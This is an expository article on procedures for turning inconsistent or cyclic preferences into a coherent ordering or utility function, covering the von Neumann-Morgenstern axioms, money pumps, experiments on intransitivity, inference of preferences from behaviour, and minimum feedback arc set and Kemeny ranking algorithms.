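# Turning inconsistent preferences into a coherent utility function: the procedures and how far their results can be trusted

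## What a utility function requires and how preferences fall short of it

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person likes better. Economics, decision theory and parts of computer science use these functions as their standard description of anyone who chooses, and assume that the person takes the available option with the highest number. The description works only if the person's preferences are consistent, and those of real people, organisations and AI systems often aren't. They can be circular, leave some options unranked, or change depending on which other options are available.

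Researchers in several fields have devised procedures that turn inconsistent preferences into a consistent ordering or a utility function. Each procedure has to change or add something, and another procedure may change something else. So it is fair to ask how much of each result comes from the preferences and how much from arbitrary choices in the procedure.

Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and held that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the change from this view to Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto, around 1900. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons. In the modern theory, utility numbers only represent a person's preferences, so if those preferences conflict, there is no underlying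 quantity that could resolve the conflict.

### Rankings and numbers

A preference relation is a record of which options a person ranks at least as high as which others. The usual symbol is ≿, so that X ≿ Y means "X ranks at least as high as Y". Three further notions follow from it:

- **Strict preference**, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- **Indifference**, X ∼ Y: both hold, so the person ranks the two as equal.
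- **A gap**, X ∥ Y: neither holds, so the person has not ranked the two at all.

Indifference is easy to confuse with a gap in preferences, because in both cases the person has no favourite. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells them apart by making one option slightly worse. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the orange if the apple costs five cents, but someone who cannot compare the two fruits may still be unable to compare them at that price.

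Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of options, if only as equal. They are transitive if A over B and B over C always bring A over C. For a finite set of options these two properties are all that a utility function needs, and building one takes a single step: score each option by the number of options that it ranks at least as high as. If X ≻ Y, then by transitivity X ranks at least as high as everything that Y does, and X also counts itself, which Y does not. So X gets the higher score. (With infinitely many options a further condition is necessary.)

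The scores form an ordinal utility: only their order has meaning, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 900, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility, the differences also have meaning, as they do on a thermometer, where 43 °C is as far above 41 °C as 29 °C is above 27 °C. Determining these differences requires more information than a ranking, which choices between gambles can provide.

### The four axioms and their theorem

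A gamble, in this literature, is an option that yields several outcomes with stated probabilities. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of utility on preferences between gambles. In the form now standard it has four axioms, which apply to all gambles X, Y and Z:

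- **Completeness.** The person ranks every pair: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- **Transitivity.** Rankings carry along a chain: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- **Continuity.** Nothing is so good or so bad that no odds can balance it: if X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then for some probability p, pX + (1−p)Z ∼ Y.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same thing into both sides changes nothing: X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≿ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p greater than 0 and up to 1.

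The theorem then gives a function u on outcomes such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: EU(X) = Σ p(o)·u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under X. The axioms are both necessary and sufficient for such a function to exist (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*). *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the function exists and is unique in the sense explained below.

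A small example shows how the axioms produce the numbers. Suppose someone prefers a week by the sea to a week in the hills, and the hills to staying at home. We can set u(sea) = 1 and u(home) = 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between the sea and home that she finds as good as the hills. If that gamble gives a 0.7 chance of the sea, then u(hills) = 0.7. Now suppose she is offered a coin toss between the hills and home. Independence lets us replace the hills in the toss with the gamble she ranks equal to them, which leaves a 0.35 chance of the sea and a 0.65 chance of home. The expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0, which is also 0.35. Every gamble over the three holidays can be reduced in this way to some chance of the sea, with home otherwise. The axioms imply that she prefers the larger chance of the sea, and by transitivity she ranks the original gambles in the same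 order.

The values of 1 for the sea and 0 for home were arbitrary. Using 150 and 50 instead would put the hills at 120 and leave every comparison between gambles unchanged. By the theorem, if preferences satisfy the axioms, any two utility functions for them differ only in their zero and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. On every such scale, the step from home to the hills is 7/3 of the step from the hills to the sea. This ratio describes her attitude to gambles and need not describe how much she enjoys each holiday. A more cautious person with the same tastes might give the hills 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale.

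### Four faults

Most real preferences break at least one of the axioms or an assumption behind them. The procedures in this field deal with four kinds of fault.

The first is the cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same to her. She prefers one lump to two and two to three, but she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Organisations can produce cycles even when every member is consistent. If a third of a committee ranks A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then one two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

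The second fault is gaps in preferences, as with the apple and the orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that information or reflection would fill in exactly one way, gaps that one could fill in several ways, and gaps that nothing resolves. Its example of the last kind is the choice between destroying the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda to extinction. When a procedure fills the first kind of gap, it may uncover an existing preference, but filling the other two kinds requires inventing one.

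Preferences can also depend on the menu, which is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion, or on the broader context. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes the apple if there is also an orange. Another guest stays when the host offers tea, but goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine. The second guest's behavior seems reasonable, since the guest has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine. But a utility function that assigns one fixed number to each of "apple", "tea" and "go home" cannot reproduce either guest's choices.

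The fourth fault, violating independence, appears only with gambles. A traveller prefers a guaranteed seat on the slow train to a 90% chance of a seat on the fast one, with the trip cancelled if she doesn't get the seat. When she is told that a coin toss will first decide whether the trip happens at all, she prefers the chance of the fast train. The toss is equally likely to cancel either plan, so under independence her preference should not change. The best-known violations are the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

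### A cycle with numbers

One small example will serve for comparing the procedures. A person has compared three options and reports how strongly she prefers one to the other in each pair:

- A over B, with strength 7
- B over C, with strength 5
- C over A, with strength 3

No utility function fits these preferences. Even an ordinal one would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. If the reported strengths are treated as differences in utility, we can also measure the inconsistency. The differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) must add up to 0 whatever the utilities are, but the reported strengths add up to 15.

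Consistent strengths of preference must meet a stricter condition than a consistent ranking. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on how to repair preferences that break the four axioms, tests strengths for consistency by whether they add along a chain. If a person prefers A to B by 7 and B to C by 5, she must prefer A to C by 12 to pass. If she reported preferring A to C by 2, her ranking would still be consistent, but her strengths would not.

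The money pump is decision theorists' standard argument that a cycle is a defect. If the strengths are dollar amounts, she would pay up to $7 to exchange B for A. She owns A, and a dealer offers her three trades in turn, each for a dollar less than the most she would pay.

| Trade | The most she would pay | Price | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | $3 | $2 | $2 |
| C for B | $5 | $4 | $6 |
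| B for A | $7 | $6 | $12 |

She has A again and is $12 poorer, and the dealer can start over. One round could cost her at most $15, the amount by which her preference strengths fail to cancel. In the original story, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap among three job contracts, or $60 a round.

The pump relies on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out. It must be possible to combine money with the options, and however much the person has already paid, there must still be some price at which she accepts the next trade. The pump also relies on her taking each offer as if it were the last. If she knows the whole sequence in advance, she can see that once she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending with A, and she prefers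 the C she already has. So she stops after the first trade, having paid $2 for C, which she considers a good deal.

Gustafsson grants this objection but replies that people who look ahead can still lose money to other sequences of offers. In one version, using the present numbers, the dealer first offers to leave if she pays $6 to keep A. If she refuses, the dealer will offer B in exchange for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, C for A at no charge. She could keep A for free by refusing every offer, but reasoning backwards leads her to pay. At the last offer she would take C over A, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A at a cost of $6 and B, and she pays because A is worth $7 more to her than B.

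The argument doesn't depend on such dealers being common. It is meant to show that her preferences can lead her, even when she fully understands the situation, to pay for what she could have had for nothing. If it succeeds, she has a reason to change her preferences, but it doesn't show which of the three comparisons she should change, so a repair procedure has to add its own criterion for choosing.

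### Who needs repairs, and the standing of the axioms

Decision analysts face this problem when a client choosing a building design cares about cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety, and these criteria favor different designs. The analyst still has to recommend one. Welfare economists face it when they measure people's well-being by how far they get what they prefer. If someone's preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, this measure doesn't determine which option would leave that person best off. Many who hold this view of welfare already filter out misinformed or self-defeating wishes, a practice known as laundering preferences. The choice of filter is contentious, and anyone who makes it on another person's behalf can be accused of paternalism.

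Designers of AI systems that learn what people want face a similar difficulty. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes an assistant that serves a gambling addict. The assistant finds a cycle in the user's preferences that predictably loses them money at the casino, although they care about money. Copying the cycle would serve the user poorly, but removing it means deciding which of their preferences to override. The systems' own preferences may also need repair, because training does not usually give them a utility function. Theorists of agents whose values form separately in different contexts expect those values to conflict. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is one theory of this kind. According to the post *Shard Theory*, it holds that human values are sets of heuristics that particular situations activate.

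People with inconsistent preferences could reject the four axioms as a target, as some theorists do. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. Many people reject completeness because they think some gaps in preferences are perfectly reasonable. The essay on repairs adopts the axioms only as the current state of the art, and gives a 57% chance that something better will replace them. Walasek and Brown (2023) go further and deny that people value everything on a common scale. They argue that people can compare options only with reference to some particular value, which may reflect their goals or current state, and that no such value covers every choice. On that view, we should expect people to choose inconsistently, and a single utility function would describe something they do not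 have.

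## Deciding whether an inconsistency is an error or part of the preferences

A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may have misread a question or answered carelessly, in which case asking her again will probably remove the cycle. But she may also follow a rule of choice that produces the same cycle every time, and then removing it means overruling a real preference. Or the descriptions of the options may be too coarse. If "A" means one thing to her next to B and another next to C, the analyst should list it as two options, and her preferences need no repair. The three answers alone don't show which explanation is correct.

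### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known search for stable cycles in 1969. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the prizes in 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
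| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Tversky thought that some people compare such gambles using a lexicographic semiorder, which means they choose the larger prize if the chances of winning look about the same, and the better chance otherwise. The chances differ by only 1/24 between neighboring gambles, so a person with this rule picks a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But she picks e over a, because she notices the difference of 4/24. This cycle comes from following her rule correctly, so she would make the same choices if asked again.

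From 18 volunteers Tversky selected eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles in between to keep them from remembering their answers. People often choose differently when the same pair comes up again, so Tversky needed a definition of preference that allows for this. He counted x as preferred to y if the person chose x at least half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, weak stochastic transitivity. Write P(x,y) for the probability that she chooses x over y:

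If P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½.

Tversky found violations of transitivity and concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a corrected statistical test, and only one of the eight participants still showed a significant violation. Tversky had also selected those eight because he expected them to violate transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues nevertheless count 110 later studies that cite the experiment as showing that people violate transitivity or rational choice more generally.

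### Mixtures of consistent orderings

Even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not settle the matter, because a person can violate it while having a consistent ordering at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of three places is closest to the classroom where she has just taught:

- On Mondays she ranks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) over the coffee shop (C).
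- On Wednesdays she ranks B over C over A.
- On Fridays she ranks C over A over B.

Her rankings on different days match those of different members of the divided committee described earlier, so her choices form the same cycle of two-thirds majorities.

The mixture model generalises the example. It assumes that on each occasion a person chooses by some linear order, meaning a complete and transitive ranking without ties, and that the order may vary between occasions. P(x,y) is then the total probability of all the orders that put x above y. The model is less permissive than it sounds. Whenever an order puts z above x, it must also put y above x or z above y. So the probability of choosing z over x can't exceed the sum of the other two:

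1 − P(x,z) ≤ [1 − P(x,y)] + [1 − P(y,z)], or P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This condition is the triangle inequality. The academic only just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time violates it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though her majority choices are transitive. For up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit some mixture of linear orders.

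Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice proportions outside these limits, but only one exceeded them by more than chance could plausibly explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only one student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets. The test would probably have caught more violations if there had been many, since in simulations it rejected the model for 77% of data sets generated from randomly chosen probabilities that violated it. Counting cycles would have been misleading here, because one of the student's two significant violations involved 29 cyclical triples and twelve data sets that passed the test had more.

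### Later tests

Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that a good fit with the mixture model doesn't prove that a person is transitive. Suppose someone answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three preferences. She is intransitive in every round, yet her choice proportions are almost the same as the academic's and satisfy the triangle inequality. To tell the two people apart, an analyst needs to know which answers each person gave in the same round.

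Michael Birnbaum's true and error model uses repeated questions to separate errors from real preferences. It assumes that a person's preferences, which may be intransitive, stay fixed within a round, and that she answers each question wrongly with some probability e. If she answers the same question twice, her answers will differ with probability 2e(1−e), so an 18% rate of reversals implies e = 0.1. In 2007, Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez applied the model to 327 people who had chosen between versions of Tversky's gambles. For one set of three choices, they estimated that about 1% of people had truly intransitive preferences.

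Two other experiments looked for cycles that particular theories predict, such as regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, tailored the choices to each participant's measured attitudes and still found only a few cycles.

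Gambles can be designed to produce more circular choices. For example, suppose three gambles each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first; $1, $6 or $8 in the second; and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. If the gambles are resolved independently, the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the first. Anyone who picks the gamble in each pair that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered noise as an explanation.

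Response times provide further evidence. People tend to answer slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to tip the choice. If most cycles came from noise, they should usually include a slow answer. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) checked this in two existing data sets. Participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 21% of the possible cycles in the first and 15% in the second. Every choice was faster than the participant's median in 54% of the violations in the first data set and 90% of those in the second.

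Their stricter test compares how often a person chose x within t seconds with how often she chose y within t seconds. If x is ahead for some time limits and never behind, they conclude that she really prefers x. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one. All three preferences passed the test. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, since the participant chose the better odds when the two gambles were close and the bigger prize when they were further apart.

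Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such a cycle. But their proof assumes that stronger preferences produce faster answers and that the noise in each comparison averages out to zero. If a person misjudges one pair in the same direction every time, their test will count the misjudgment as a preference. So whether a cycle is classed as an error depends partly on what the analyst calls noise. For ordinary gambles, noise is a sensible first guess about a stranger's cycle, but that guess needs checking for each person.

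### Describing the options more finely

A stable cycle may still come from how the analyst labels the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. "Home" therefore covers two outcomes for Maurice, and separating them removes the cycle. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

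Broome worries that the same move could make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the general recipe for removing any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. If an analyst may always do this, the transitivity axiom rules out no pattern of choices.

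In the earlier cycle, the person preferred A to B by 7, B to C by 5 and C to A by 3. If we split A into "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" and set the utility of "A instead of C" to 0, then C is at 3, B at 8 and "A instead of B" at 15. The two versions of A now differ by 15 points, the amount by which her preference strengths failed to cancel around the cycle. This redescription is believable only if she cares that much about which option she turned down.

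Broome therefore proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice qualifies because it makes staying home worse. Filipović objects that this rule is circular in harder cases. Suppose Maurice would instead feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. We can't decide whether that feeling makes staying home a different outcome without already knowing whether it gives him a good reason to prefer one version of staying home to the other. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in only some domains.

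James Dreier proposed a test that relies more on the person. The analyst asks Maurice whether he chooses mountaineering over home because of how the two options relate. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Dreier also wanted Maurice to confirm his answer by hypothetically preferring home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. She need not have the preference Dreier asks for, and the outcome to split is Rome. An analyst therefore can't tell from the choices which option to redescribe, but can tell from the person's reasons.

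### Why behavior alone cannot identify the error

The same difficulty arises more generally when an observer tries to infer what someone wants from everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. The observer sees only her behavior and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

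Many pairs fit. Here are three for the person who takes A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for each of the three choices she makes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for each of the three choices she makes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the option with the higher reward, except that it gets A and C the wrong way round | 1 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C |

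In the first row she is perfectly rational, because the reward for A depends on what else was available, as in Filipović's recipe. In the second row, she does the worst she can every time. Two other pairs resemble the third, which may look the most sensible, but place the mistake in the comparison of A with B or of B with C. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. More observation can't show which pair is right, since the argument assumes that the observer can predict everything she will do.

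Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and a program that already contains the behavior needs only a little extra code to produce the first or second row. So these two explanations are close to the shortest possible. A believable account of a real person is probably longer, since it must also specify her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any believable account also gives another account that is almost as short, in which she wants the opposite.

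The proof shows that the absurd explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language. The claim that believable ones are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the reversal is enough to rule out simplicity as a criterion, because an explanation that gives a person the exact opposite of their wishes is about as simple as one that gets their wishes right. An observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

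### Assuming particular biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes its assumptions about why choices are inconsistent explicit. It allows for random noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

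In their example, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. A naive planner does this because she doesn't foresee the temptation, while a sophisticated planner with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the store. The program starts with a range of possible tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the path. After observing a person end up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A version that didn't allow for impatience inferred that she prefers donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

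The assumption makes it possible to infer that someone wants what she mostly fails to choose, as with a smoker who wishes to quit. It also excludes planners that seek the lowest reward, because none is on the list. But the answer depends on the list and on the starting probabilities. For example, the figure of 0.59 rises if the program starts with a lower probability of high noise. Evans and colleagues compared the program's answer with the judgments of 50 people, of whom 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That agrees with the program but is also compatible with an even split. Corrections for the ways people misjudge risk depend on the same kind of assumption.

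A different assumption, suited to people who are still learning, is that they choose badly at first and improve with experience. Under this assumption, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that some methods can recover a person's preferences, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

### Checks to make before a repair

The easiest check is to ask the questions again, with other questions in between. Suppose a person with transitive preferences gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently. She will give cyclical answers to three questions in 9% of rounds, but will repeat the same cycle in two consecutive rounds less than 1% of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore unlikely to be noise of this kind. The repeats shouldn't be too far apart, because preferences drift. In Birnbaum's reanalysis of the data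 on the 18 students, 15 gave less similar answers the further apart two rounds were.

An analyst should also repeat the questions in a different order and switch which option comes first in each. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order alone can change how people assess their own values. If the cycle disappears or reverses when the order changes, the questionnaire produced it.

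If the inconsistency survives, the analyst can show her the three answers side by side and ask about them. She may withdraw one as a mistake, which settles which comparison to change. She may give a reason like Maurice's, which shows which option to split. If she stands by all three, any repair will override a considered preference. The analyst may also talk her into an answer. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky argued to participants for one answer to Allais's problem, and some of them changed their minds about what was rational. It is safer to put the case for each of the three comparisons and ask again on another day.

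## Breaking cycles by changing as few comparisons as possible

If a person stands by every comparison in a cycle, or nobody can ask her again, an analyst who needs a consistent ordering has to overrule at least one comparison. The obvious policy is to overrule as little as possible, but that can mean overruling the fewest comparisons or the weakest ones, and the two can produce different orderings.

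### Cycles as loops of arrows

A directed graph can represent a person's preferences, with a point for each option and an arrow from X to Y whenever the person strictly prefers X to Y. A cycle of preferences appears as a loop of arrows, and a gap as a missing arrow. If every pair of options has exactly one arrow between them, mathematicians call the graph a tournament, because it could also record who beat whom in a competition where every player meets every other.

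A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops. A minimum feedback arc set is one with the fewest arrows. If the arrows have weights, such as strengths of preference, a minimum-weight feedback arc set is one with the lowest total weight.

Finding the fewest arrows to remove is equivalent to finding the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If the options are listed from best to worst, every loop contains at least one arrow that points backward, so the backward arrows of any order form a feedback arc set. Conversely, once a minimum feedback arc set is removed, some order makes all the remaining arrows point forward. The removed arrows all point backward in that order, since any that pointed forward could have stayed. In a tournament, an analyst can reverse these arrows instead of removing them, and *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) notes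 that this turns the graph directly into a consistent ranking.

Voting theorists know the same two problems under other names. A Slater ranking contradicts the majority on as few pairs of candidates as possible (Conitzer 2005, *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*). A Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, minimizes the total number of disagreements with the individual voters, counting one for every pair that a voter ranks the other way.

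Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why Kemeny's rule is the weighted version of the problem. Any ranking of X and Y disagrees with at least the smaller of the two camps of voters. If it goes against the majority, it disagrees with the larger camp, and the extra cost is the majority's margin. So for any ranking,

total disagreements = (sum of the smaller camps) + (sum of the margins of the majorities it contradicts).

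The first sum is the same for every ranking, so only the margins of the contradicted majorities matter. If the divided committee, whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, has three members, every majority is 2 to 1 and the smaller camps add up to 3. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only the majority for C over A, which has a margin of 1, so it has 4 disagreements in total. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also have 4, so all three are Kemeny rankings.

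Larger majorities would have prevented this. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) uses the classical result that majorities of more than two-thirds on every pair can't form a cycle. If more than two-thirds prefer A to B and more than two-thirds prefer B to C, then more than a third hold both preferences and so rank A above C, which leaves fewer than two-thirds who could prefer C to A.

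### Two algorithms with the same output

niplav, the pseudonymous author of *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, applies these ideas to the preferences of a single agent and gives two algorithms. One goes through every possible linear order. For each, it counts the edits, meaning the arrows that one would have to add or remove to turn the recorded preferences into that order, and it keeps all the orders with the lowest count.

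The other finds every minimum feedback arc set. For each set, it removes those comparisons and sorts the options by the rest. To sort, it repeatedly takes an option that no remaining option beats and puts it next in the ranking. If several options qualify, it tries each one as the next choice.

niplav proves that the two algorithms always return the same orders. The core of the proof is a count. Suppose the record has e arrows. A linear order of n options has N = n(n−1)/2 arrows, one for each pair. If reaching a particular order requires removing r arrows, then e − r arrows survive and N − (e − r) are missing. The number of edits is

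r + N − (e − r) = (N − e) + 2r.

The term N − e is the same for every order, so the closest orders are those that require removing the fewest arrows. Filling a gap takes one edit in either direction, so the edit distance gives no reason to prefer one direction. If the record is empty, every linear order is equally close.

In the running example, with strengths of 7 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 3 for C over A, there are six orders to check:

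| Order | Contradicted comparisons | Edits | Strength given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 2 | 7 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 4 | 12 |

Without the strengths, the first three orders tie. Each option comes first in one of them and last in another, so the repair doesn't determine which option is best. Once the strengths are counted, A, B, C wins because it reverses only the weakest comparison, which has strength 3. If she had reported 6 instead of 3, B over C would have been the weakest comparison and the answer would have been C, A, B.

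Which comparisons are given up can also depend on whether the analyst minimizes the sum of their strengths or the sum of the squares. Suppose two cycles share a comparison of strength 5, each also contains a separate comparison of strength 3, and all the others are much stronger. The shared comparison has a strength of 5 and the two weaker ones total 6, so the analyst gives up the shared one. With squares, the totals are 25 and 18, so the analyst gives up the two weaker ones instead. This can't happen with a single cycle, because the weakest comparison also has the smallest square.

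*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) considers a case in which probability theory determines the weights. The comparisons are independent, and each comes with a probability p that X belongs above Y. If each comparison's weight is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), then the order that overrides the least total weight is also the most likely one. Strengths measured in dollars or on a ten-point scale have no such justification as weights.

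In their four-option example, the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons does not contradict the least total weight. The weights are 25 for C over A, 15 for A over B, 8 for A over D, 6 for D over C, 5 for B over C and 2 for B over D. The order A, B, D, C contradicts only one comparison, but it is the strongest, with a weight of 25. The order C, A, B, D contradicts two, with a combined weight of 11. In random examples of the same type, the order with the fewest contradictions failed to minimize the contradicted weight in 15% of cases with four options and 64% with 32.

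### Computing a repair

Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard. This means that a method that always found one in time polynomial in the number of options could also be used to solve many other problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found a way to do that. Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since 18 options can be ordered in about 6.4 quadrillion ways.

In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four voters, and asked whether the same is true with three. Peters showed in July 2026 that it is, using a proof that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in about four hours and that he then simplified. Madarasi independently proved the same result, and also showed that even checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is hard.

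Exact methods still work for small or well-structured cases, and an analyst can often split the problem first. If a person prefers every option in one group to every option in another, all the best orders keep the first group on top, so the analyst can rank each group separately. Conitzer adds that if all the options in a group beat and lose to the same outside options, some best order keeps the group together. The analyst can then treat the group as a single option with more weight before ranking the options within it.

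The remaining search needn't look at every order. Dynamic programming builds the ranking from the top. The number of comparisons changed by placing an option next depends only on which options are already above it, not on their order, so the program needs to store just one best arrangement for each set of options, or 262,144 arrangements for 18 options. Integer programming can work with a growing list of cycles. It finds the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle listed so far, looks for a cycle that survives, adds it to the list, and repeats until none survives.

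With hundreds of options, analysts usually settle for an approximation. The best known is the pivot algorithm, published by Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman in 2005. It picks a random option as the pivot, puts everything that beats the pivot above it and everything else below it, then repeats this within each part (described in Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, 2006, *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*). When every pair of options has a winner and all comparisons count equally, the resulting order contradicts on average at most three times as many comparisons as the best order does.

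The algorithm contradicts a comparison only when it puts X above the pivot and Y below it although the person prefers Y to X. X, the pivot and Y then form a cycle, and every repair has to contradict at least one comparison in that cycle. This is why the algorithm can't do much worse than the best repair. In the running example, choosing A as the pivot gives C, A, B, choosing B gives A, B, C, and choosing C gives B, C, A. All three are best repairs if we ignore the strengths. If we count them, the contradicted comparison has an average strength of 5, compared with 3 for the best order.

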